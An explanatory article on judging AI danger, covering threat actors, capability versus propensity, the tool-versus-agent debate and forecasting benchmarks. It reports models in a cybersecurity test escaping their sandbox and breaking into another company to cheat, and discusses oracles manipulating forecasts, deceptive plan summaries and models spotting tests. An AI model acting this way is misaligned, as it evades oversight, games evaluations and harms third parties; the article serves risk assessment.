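# Judging how dangerous a powerful AI system is: what it can do and who controls it

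## What the danger of an AI system depends on

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, a forecast or code. Most current models learned to do this from very large amounts of data. The strongest are general-purpose, so the same model can summarise a patient's file, write software and plan a journey. This breadth makes their danger hard to judge because an assessor, unlike an engineer inspecting a reactor, must first find out what the operators will use the model for.

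Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. A hospital's technicians run it on the hospital's own network and repair the flaws it finds, which makes the hospital safer. A lone criminal wants to extort money from hospitals but has never managed to break into one. He runs the same model on the same kind of network and gains the skill he lacked. A state intelligence agency already employs people with that skill, but the model helps them find more flaws faster, and the agency has the money and patience to use every one. In the last case, there may be no hostile person. Someone gives the model a goal and a connection to other computers, lets it carry out the steps itself, and stops watching.

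Something close to that last case has already happened. Carter Musheno describes the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an article for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Hugging Face also used AI in its response to the break-in, reconstructing more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

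### Four things to establish

The danger of an AI system depends on what it can do, who directs it, what access they have to it, and how exposed the target is. An assessor has to establish all four because the danger can change even when the model stays the same.

Assessors use the term threat actor for any person, group or state that might use a system to cause harm. To show how danger depends on who directs the system, Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's skills, money, materials and contacts to the rungs of a ladder leading up to it. A state or a trained expert starts with many rungs in place, a novice with few, and AI adds some of the missing ones. For example, it may explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the source. The height of the gate stands for how hard the outcome is for that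 actor to reach, not how bad it would be. A new rung matters most to an actor who lacked only that one. It does little for a novice who is still missing ten others or a state that already had it.

Access means what a user can do with the system, and it depends partly on the difference between a model and a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with OpenAI's products: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. Someone who types questions into ChatGPT can do little more than query it. OpenAI can add safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as a filter that blocks requests for malicious software. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Anyone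 who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. Some developers publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". If a criminal downloads such a model, nobody can cut off their access by closing an account.

Exposure is how vulnerable the target is to attack. A hospital that repaired its security flaws last week can stop a criminal's attack that would have succeeded if it had put off the repairs. Exposure also differs by field. An AI system can carry out much of a computer attack because the attack takes place entirely online, but a person who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and a laboratory, however good the AI's advice is.

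The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in 2025, contains a similar list. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The possible sources of large-scale risk it lists include the model's capabilities and tendencies, its access to tools, how its developer releases it, the number, capacity and motivation of people who might misuse it, and the vulnerability of the surroundings it could affect. Analysts still disagree about how to combine such factors in one estimate.

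### Why capability is a source of risk and not the risk itself

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues against judging an AI system's danger directly from its test scores, which are the focus of much public argument about dangerous AI. The paper, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, states, "Model capabilities should be viewed as risk sources, not risks in themselves."

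The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, and a test score measures neither. For the harm to happen, someone has to want it, get the system to help, complete the steps the system can't help with, and find a vulnerable target. According to Jackson and colleagues, AI can aid a computer attack by making each step more likely to succeed, allowing more attacks in the same time, enabling people who lacked the skill, and helping to coordinate the stages. Which of these effects matters most depends on the scenario, so the same rise in a test score can increase the risk greatly in one setting and barely at all in another. An assessor who leaves out the actors and targets can therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk.

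Capability still matters. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the AI Act, large-scale risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that developers generally assess certain capabilities as part of their safety procedures because they regard them as precursors of risk. Capability is also the factor they can test themselves before release, when nobody yet knows who the users will be. It limits how much a model can contribute to deliberate harm. For example, a model that cannot find flaws in software won't help a hacker break into a network. But a lack of capability can cause accidents, as when a system confidently recommends the wrong dose of a drug.

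### Predicting the world and steering it

An AI system's abilities can be divided into predicting and steering. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI far beyond human ability would wipe out humanity. They define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world," as quoted in Reason's sceptical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. The distinction is useful even to someone who rejects the book's conclusion. An online supplement, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, gives a narrow example of each. The stock market predicts, because today's share price is a decent guide to tomorrow's, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever its opponent does.

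Anyone can grade a prediction by waiting to see what happens, but the scoring rule matters. Suppose a forecaster, human or machine, believes the sky will be blue with a probability of 80 percent and grey with a probability of 20 percent. If the reward is the probability given to the colour that turns up, the honest answer earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the grey days.) Claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8 on average, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If the reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest answer scores best, averaging about −0.50. A claim of 99 percent blue averages about −0.93, and a claim of certainty brings an infinite penalty the first time the sky is grey. The logarithm also gives the same total whether the forecaster treats the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground as one question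 or two. Forecasters who start from the same information tend to agree more as they improve, because they are checking their predictions against the same reality.

Steering has no such common end point. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, but nobody can judge how well either is doing without knowing what he is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either does so wastefully or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a "utility function" that ranks the possible outcomes and weighs them against one another. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't determine which outcomes rank higher.

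This is a reason to measure prediction and action separately. A tester can score forecasts against events, but a test of action has to specify a goal, and the tester can't tell from success at that goal what the system would pursue if someone else, or nobody, chose the goal. The division is an idealisation, as its proponents admit. Real AI systems have no separate parts for prediction and action, and good prediction often requires action. For example, a scientist who wants to predict how matter behaves must plan experiments and change the plan when they fail.

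That overlap contributes to a long dispute over whether an AI system is safe as long as it only gives answers. A tool AI gives answers, forecasts or plans and leaves the acting to people. For example, it lists the flaws in the hospital's network, and a technician decides what to do about them. An agent carries out the steps itself, so it would log in and repair the flaws.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

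Skill at steering is a capability. Capability here means what a system can do when its users get the best out of it, whether or not it normally does so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this idea, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". If a chatbot refuses to write malicious code but writes it well when a user rewords the request, it already had the capability when it refused.

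A propensity is a tendency, and the one that matters most for danger is how likely a system is to do something harmful that nobody asked for. An agent that deletes files it was not told to touch shows this propensity. A system can be strong in a capability but weak in a related propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, which makes it less likely to succeed at persuasion. The paper, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, proposes a way to measure such tendencies.

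The researchers model capability and propensity differently. In the usual model of a test, more ability is always better, because the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty of the task. But a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. A financial adviser, for example, serves clients badly by taking every risk or by taking none. The researchers therefore give each task a lower and an upper bound and expect success when the system's propensity lies between them. They used prompts to push language models to different points on a propensity scale from −3 to +3, and found that among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in performance.

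The measurements are still rough. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, extended the method to 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power. To check their test questions, they had one model judge which range of the scale each question called for, without seeing the range the question's generator had recorded. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5 percent of 8,374 questions, and for 83.2 percent both ends were within one level. Also, if a prompt can change a propensity, a measurement describes the model under the instructions used in the test, and a hostile user will write different ones.

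*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, like the criminal who attacks a hospital, and the system may work exactly as its designers intended. In misalignment, the system pursues ends that conflict with what people wanted, even though their intentions were good, as when OpenAI's models broke into another company to cheat on a test. The third group is systemic risks, such as mass unemployment, for which no single user or system is to blame. Grey and Segerie concede that most real cases will mix the categories.

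Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may faithfully help a malicious user, and misaligned without being dangerous. A translation program that flatters its user's prose against instructions is misaligned but poses no threat. Fixing misalignment can even make misuse easier if the fix makes the system reliably do whatever its user wants. The risk of misuse therefore depends largely on whose wishes the system follows. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a tendency to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. A model that follows society's norms would refuse to help a malicious user.

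### Who makes the assessments

Developers test their own models first and have the fullest access to them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, and a company that tests its own product has an interest in the result. Governments have therefore set up their own testing bodies, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Independent organisations also test models, including METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

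Under the European Commission's code, developers should bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The code suggests giving evaluators at least 20 working days for most tests and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must also be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, since otherwise the results would reflect the evaluators' own lack of skill. Even then, Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators could miss a dangerous capability before release.

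A developer also knows its model far better than it knows the criminals, agencies and hospitals that partly determine the danger. Musheno recommends that the American centre develop its tests with the departments responsible for defence, energy and health, the national laboratories and the cybersecurity agency. The recommended tests would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a given model.

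## Whether a system that only answers questions can be dangerous

An assessor first has to decide whether a system that takes no actions needs testing. A program that lists the flaws in a hospital's network can't break into that network if it has no connection to it. If that made the program safe, an assessor could approve every answer-only system without testing it and spend the time on agents.

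### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for treating systems that only answer questions as a safer class. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected, among other things, that its researchers had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

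Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs with two steps. Both first use a set of data to calculate which action would maximize a particular quantity. The tool then reports that action to its user, along with the effects it would probably have on the way and other actions that score well, while the agent carries the action out.

His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. If engineers connected the same calculation to a car's steering and brakes, they would have an agent.

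Karnofsky concluded that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because its instructions are to find and describe the action that would maximise P, not to bring about a high P in the world. It may misunderstand a question and rank a bad option first, but the user can still reject it. Some critics replied that a tool would have to act to gather data. He answered, in a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), that a tool treats its data, D, as fixed. If more data would help, it reports what to collect and how, and a person decides whether to do so.

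Eliezer Yudkowsky had already disputed this picture, arguing that picking a correct answer out of countless wrong ones is itself a search for a target, and so a kind of goal. *Oracle AI* (2024), a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes the worry that a system with this goal could have a use for power and resources that nobody meant to give it, since more computing power would help it find correct answers. Karnofsky found Yudkowsky's argument vague and pointed out that ordinary software also searches for answers, yet works well as a tool.

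Today's language models don't quite fit either account. Training produces the calculation, so it isn't a step that programmers wrote and can read. A developer can leave out the execution step by connecting the model only to a screen, but can't confirm from the code that the calculation has no aim beyond answering. It is therefore much easier for an assessor to check that a system takes no actions than to check that it has no reason to mislead.

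The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a finer division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarised in Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly toward long-term goals. A tool, in Bostrom's narrow sense, does not pursue goals, whereas an oracle may be a goal-directed agent that can act only through its answers. On the hospital's network, an oracle or a tool would list the flaws, a genie would repair a server when told to, and a sovereign would keep the network secure for years and decide for itself what that required.

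Bostrom argues that each type of system can more or less do what the others do. A genie asked for a blueprint works as an oracle, and an oracle works, in effect, as a genie if its user carries out every instruction it gives. The type therefore determines who takes the last step, but does little to limit what the system can eventually bring about. Bostrom also warns that people might misuse an oracle even if it works as intended.

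### The argument from catastrophic tools

The case for danger has three premises: a system can supply plans or technologies of great destructive power, some people would use them, and nobody can stop all of those people. If all three are true, a system can contribute to a catastrophe without taking a single action. Grace, Young and Hart (2024), in AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, collect several versions of the argument, along with objections to them. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.)

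A system that only produces text can produce a complete piece of malicious software, because software is text. Some other weapons need more than a design, which is a possible objection to the premise about destructive technologies. The basic principles of the first atomic bombs have been public for decades, but a terrorist who understands them still needs enriched uranium. The premise also covers future technologies. Grace and colleagues give molecular nanotechnology and engineered plagues as examples of dangers that AI might bring closer, and nobody knows whether the next such invention will depend on a material as scarce as enriched uranium.

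Very few people want mass destruction, and those who do have usually needed help. A large project takes many workers, and most people would refuse to work on a genocide or would report it. Grace and colleagues describe how AI could weaken this protection by replacing the workers. An answer-only system would replace fewer of them than an agent would, since it can replace a chemist's advice but not the person who carries the equipment. Even people who don't want a catastrophe might accept the risk of causing one with the system's answers, such as a government seeking a military advantage or a gang seeking a ransom.

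The premise that nobody can stop them all is the hardest to judge, because the same systems also help defenders. Grace and colleagues point out that if AI speeds up thinking in general, it should also speed up the work that reduces such risks. But defenders have to protect every hospital, while an attacker needs only one that is behind on its repairs. Some technologies may also give small groups great destructive power without giving others a matching defence. Nobody knows whether such technologies exist, or whether AI would find them before it found the remedies.

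Grace and colleagues concede that several of these arguments identify an effect without showing how large it is. That is a serious weakness in an argument that AI will destroy humanity, but an assessor needs the argument to show much less. If the three premises could hold for some answer-only system, then the fact that a system takes no actions does not justify approving it without examining what its answers contain.

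### A hostile user supplies the aim and the hands

Suppose a criminal uses a system that has no goals and no connection to anything. He asks which hospital department would pay soonest to get its files back, then asks for a program to lock them. When the program fails, he pastes in the error message and asks for a correction. He decides when to attack and when to stay hidden, and the system contributes only skill.

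A weapon can do harm without having any aims of its own, because people decide how to use it. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. People chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the operation around the worm.

The criminal and the system together make up an agent, so the danger still comes from agency, but it matters that the criminal supplies it. Police can watch a person's accounts, purchases and contacts, and one person can direct only so many attacks at a time. On the other hand, this kind of harm requires a less capable AI, so it could arrive before anyone builds a system that can plan and carry out an attack alone.

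Karnofsky designed his definition to rule out deception by the system, so a system that meets it can still be misused. Unless its developer adds safeguards, a program without aims will plan an attack as readily as it plans a route to the airport. In a 2016 passage that Grace and colleagues quote, Karnofsky warned that AI could speed up the development of enormously powerful technologies, and that terrorists or authoritarian rulers could do almost limitless damage with them.

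### A well-meaning user does not know what to ask

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a disaster that nobody intends. He imagines that, a few years later, he asks "GPT-N", a fictional successor to OpenAI's text models, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon the world has clean, almost free power. However, he never thought to ask whether anyone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. GPT-N would have answered yes, but his request for a design didn't call for that information. With the plans in wide use, other people will eventually work out how to do it, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

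Every answer in the story is true, and nobody in it means any harm. Wentworth blames the outcome on making safety depend on the user asking the right question. Powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for people, and people are least likely to foresee the dangers of those same problems. A user also can't withdraw an answer after publishing it.

He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if its operator uses it safely. Some saws now stop automatically when the blade touches skin, so the designer has dealt with the danger once, while users of an ordinary saw must avoid it on every cut. Even a small chance of error adds up over many uses. If a user of tool AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking a vital question on each use, the chance of at least one such failure in 1,000 uses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Over 5,000 uses, it is more than 99 percent.

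In the comments on the fusion story, one reader argued that nothing is inherently safe, and that people wouldn't give a knife to a baby either. Advocates of tool AI usually claim only that it would not work against its users, which the story doesn't disprove. The same reader expected people to make fewer mistakes as they learned to handle dangerous technologies, as they have for centuries. That is a fair answer for table saws, where each accident injures one person and teaches others, but a weaker one for a design that anyone can copy, because the first mistake may be catastrophic. Another commenter doubted that design was the main obstacle, because a bomb-maker would still have to obtain materials and hide the use of an enormous amount of electricity.

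A further comment suggests how a model might learn to leave out the warning. Suppose 99 percent of the people who invented such a generator noticed the danger and kept the design to themselves. The published designs would all come from the 1 percent who missed the danger, and a model that learned to imitate published writing would leave it out too.

One proposed remedy is for a system to help only when it has good reason to believe that the user understands the consequences. In the fusion case, it would bring up the bomb before handing over the design. Most checks for misuse test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but Wentworth's request was harmless. To test for this behavior, an assessor would have to give the model innocent requests with hidden dangers and see whether it mentions the dangers.

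### A prediction changes what it predicts

Forecasts can do harm even when the user asks a sensible question and gets an accurate reply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system whose election predictions influence the result.

Suppose a bank is sound as long as its depositors stay calm, and they all trust a certain forecasting system. If the system publishes a 99 percent chance that the bank will fail this week, they rush to withdraw their money and it fails. If it publishes a 99 percent chance that the bank will survive, they leave their money alone and it survives. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, both forecasts earn about −0.01, close to the maximum of zero, while a forecast of 50 percent earns −0.69 whatever happens. The rule rewards honesty about the weather, but it doesn't do so here because the forecaster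 can affect the outcome. The system scores equally well whether or not its forecast ruins the depositors.

In 2012, a reader of Karnofsky's essay worried that a powerful oracle would choose its answers in this way, without regard for human values. Whether it would depends on its training. A system trained only on old records isn't rewarded for influencing events, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. But if a system is rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts, it could learn to favor forecasts that help bring about what they predict.

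A system can influence the world without such a preference, though. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), uses Karnofsky's own example against him. Google Maps and the navigation app Waze only list routes, but so many drivers follow them that the lists change the traffic. Sending each driver down the quickest road can make driving in an area worse for everyone, and people in Los Angeles in particular have complained of this.

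Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system they call Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, users would ask it what would happen in an imagined world where the system did not exist or had no effect. A second copy of the system could block any answer likely to sway an election. Asking about an imagined world removes the incentive to manipulate people, but it makes the forecasts somewhat less accurate. For example, a forecast about a bank that ignores its own publication will be wrong if depositors read it and change what they do. Because people can still react to the answers, the second copy is needed to block the ones likely to influence them in harmful ways.

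### Human review between answer and action

Leaving the last step to people has advantages. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described several in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019). A rule that the most capable systems may only put pixels on a screen is simple, and outside auditors might be able to check it. A rule about how much independence an agent may have would be far harder to write and enforce. Byrnes also thought that a rogue employee could easily remove the restraints from a cautious agent, whereas turning an oracle into an agent would take more work. And if society must at some point agree not to build certain systems, he saw no reason not to stop at oracles, which could already speed up research and improve decisions.

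Byrnes had low confidence in all this, and he assumed that someone had first solved the problem of making oracles honest. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had reached a similar but more cautious view. According to LessWrong, they concluded in a paper that oracles are probably safer than AI systems that are free to act.

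*Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong's reply to Karnofsky, gives an example of what human review can catch. Suppose someone asks a very powerful system to prevent human suffering, and its plan is to kill everyone, one person at a time. An agent could start carrying out the plan itself, but people following a tool's instructions would refuse, or at least become suspicious after the second killing.

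A real plan would be harder to understand. It might tell its users to run a certain program, fund a certain laboratory and email a certain politician, and they would have to rely on the system's own summary to learn what these steps would lead to. Armstrong argues that if the system chose summaries according to whether people approved of them, it could describe a plan to kill everyone as a plan to cure everyone. Reviewers therefore need a way to judge a plan without relying on the system that wrote it. A technician can test each of the hospital's repairs on a spare server, but there is no comparable way to test a plan for ending suffering.

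Review also becomes less reliable with use, because, as Gwern observes, the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. A technician who has approved 400 good repairs in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. Review offers no protection against a hostile user, because the person reviewing the answer is the one who wants to do the harm.

### Why users turn tools into agents

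Even a safe tool may not remain just a tool for long. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that agents will displace tools for two reasons, the first of which is economic. People want results more than advice, and the time they spend checking limits what a faster machine can achieve. Suppose a program takes a minute to find a repair and a technician takes a minute to approve it. If the program becomes a thousand times faster, each repair still takes just over a minute, so the work goes almost twice as fast. Without the technician, a repair would take 0.06 seconds. In high-frequency trading, where firms compete over fractions of a second, few can tolerate the delay. Gwern also cites chess contests in which people played with computer help. By around 2007, he writes, players increasingly lost because of human errors, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

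His other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to spend on a problem. It can also refrain from acting, in which case it is a tool. The best agent should therefore do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has learned when to do nothing. This argument is only about performance, so a buyer who also cares about accidents could still choose the tool.

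A system that only answers questions can gradually become one that acts. A systems administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay described writing programs that answered a question and, once they were reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong adds that a tool's own advice may encourage this change. If a user asks for the most effective plan with the resources available, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it do the work.

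Karnofsky argued that the competitive pressure called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Developers have mostly pursued agents instead. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI gave subscribers paying $200 a month access to Operator, an agent that could use a web browser to fill in forms and order groceries. The following month, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were increasingly focused on agents able to do almost any task a person can.

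Gwern's economic argument has therefore held up well, but his argument about intelligence has a more mixed record. Language models gained much of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, the kind of passive training he expected to fall behind, although developers now also train them extensively by trial and error. Combining the two kinds of training makes it easier to turn a system that answers questions into an agent. A developer can put the same model behind a chat window or inside an agent, and an outsider can write a short program that runs the model's answers as commands on a computer and returns the results as the next question. An assessor who examines only the chat window will miss what the model can do once someone connects it to a computer in this way.

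## Measuring how well a system predicts real events

A plan depends on accurate forecasts, whether a person or an agent carries it out. If a gang expects a hospital to pay a ransom within a day, but technicians restore the files from a backup, the gang gains nothing, however well it wrote the malicious software. An assessor therefore needs to know how well a system predicts events. Researchers can test this in public with questions such as what next month's inflation rate will be, which give nobody dangerous information.

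### Questions nobody can answer yet

Language models are trained on a large share of the text on the internet, so a correct answer about who won an election in 2022 may show only that the training data contained the result. Testers tried to avoid this problem by asking about events after the model's knowledge cut-off, the date on which its training data ends. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for abandoning that method. First, each new model has a later cut-off, so old questions soon become useless. Second, the stated cut-off may be wrong, and later training can add newer facts. Third, developers have a financial interest in high scores, and tuning a model to a fixed set of questions is hard to detect.

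*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the ideal test as asking a model about future events, collecting its predictions and scoring them as the events unfold. The answers cannot leak because nobody knows them yet. But measuring how well a model forecasts a year ahead takes a year, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

### The Brier score

Many forecasting tests ask yes-or-no questions and grade each answer with the Brier score, (p − o)². Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Anyone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose two forecasters, Anna and Ben, answer three questions:

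| Question | Outcome (o) | Anna's p | Anna's score | Ben's p | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut interest rates in March? | Yes (1) | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Will the ceasefire collapse by June? | No (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Will the governing party lose the election? | No (0) | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.11 |

Anna came closer on two of the three questions, but Ben has the better (lower) average because squaring makes a confident mistake expensive.

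Like the logarithmic rule, the Brier score rewards honest forecasts. Someone who believes an event is 80 percent likely has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for saying so, and 0.20 for claiming certainty. But a forecaster who rules out something that then happens gets a penalty of only 1, compared with an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule, and averaging over hundreds of routine questions will hide that penalty. This matters when assessing danger, because a disaster is often an event that forecasters thought almost impossible.

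Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), convert them into a "Brier Index", (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 50. Ben scores about 66 and Anna about 58. The researchers first wrote that the index rewards honesty as the Brier score does, but withdrew the claim in March 2026. With a single question, the index equals the probability, in percent, that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it rewards overconfidence, as in the example of the blue sky. Over hundreds of questions, luck has little effect on the average Brier score, so the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears.

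### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, with "superforecasters" as its human standard. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave that name to a small group of people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) describes the 500 questions that the institute releases every two weeks. Software uses regularly updated statistics to generate 250 "dataset questions", such as whether riots in the Philippines would rise above their average for the past year. The other 250, the "market questions", come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasting sites, where they estimate the chances. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The market price, or the site's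 combined estimate, serves as the crowd's probability.

In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered questions from the benchmark. They were clearly more accurate than the best language model, which did about as well as the median forecast from a survey of the public. By October 2025, the gap had narrowed. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.131 for the older GPT-4.

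The superforecasters answered only once, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions. Because a forecaster given easier questions would score better, the researchers adjust each score for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose the market gave an event a 90 percent chance and it happened. A forecaster who said 80 percent scores 0.04 and the market scores 0.01, so the adjusted score is 0.03, slightly worse than the market. If the market had said 40 percent and the forecaster 50, the adjusted score would be 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11, much better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates the difficulty of each question from everyone's results. Older models that answered some of the same questions as other forecasters make it possible to compare the people of 2024 with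 the systems of 2026.

In July 2026, the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce a final probability. The institute tested whether the superforecasters' lead over each leading system could be luck. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a lead at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41 percent of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four values are above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers usually call a difference real.

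A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, because a small or noisy sample can fail to reveal a real difference. The institute likewise cautioned that many of the uncertainty ranges overlapped, that later outcomes could change the ranking, and that the comparison with the superforecasters of 2024 "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time." It promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

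The scores of superforecasters and AI systems have since moved even closer. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Tim Harford (2026) reported an index of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning a little over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to every event that happened and 31.1 percent to every event that didn't. Harford observes that this is much closer to guesswork than to omniscience. Some of the gap between 68.9 and omniscience probably can't be closed, but nobody knows how much.

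### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that ForecastBench compared steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from two years earlier. Those forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites controlled experiments in which teams beat individuals.

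Both complaints are fair, although the institute's human entry is the median of many people's forecasts, so it has some of a team's advantage even without discussion. Good Judgment also doubted that the market questions test judgment about unfamiliar events. One question was whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which a forecaster can largely answer from sports statistics.

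Its most serious complaint was about copying. The institute shows entrants in its main ranking the market's forecast for each market question, and a model can repeat it. Bastani and colleagues had found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers correlated almost perfectly (0.994) with the market prices in its prompts, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's method also uses the crowd's forecast. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the method compared its forecast with the market price and let a model reconsider if the two were far apart, which improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01.

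According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024, using controls to keep later information out. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, which explains why it did no better. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a single meeting is weak evidence of skill.

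### Who beats the market price

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested the complaint that forecasters merely copy the market price, using 423,396 forecasts for market questions with known outcomes. Of the 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. In that many tests, a few forecasters will appear to beat the market by luck, and after a correction for this, none demonstrably did. A forecaster that only copied the price in its prompt would fall slightly short, because that price is ten days older than the one used for comparison, which is the market price on the day forecasts are due.

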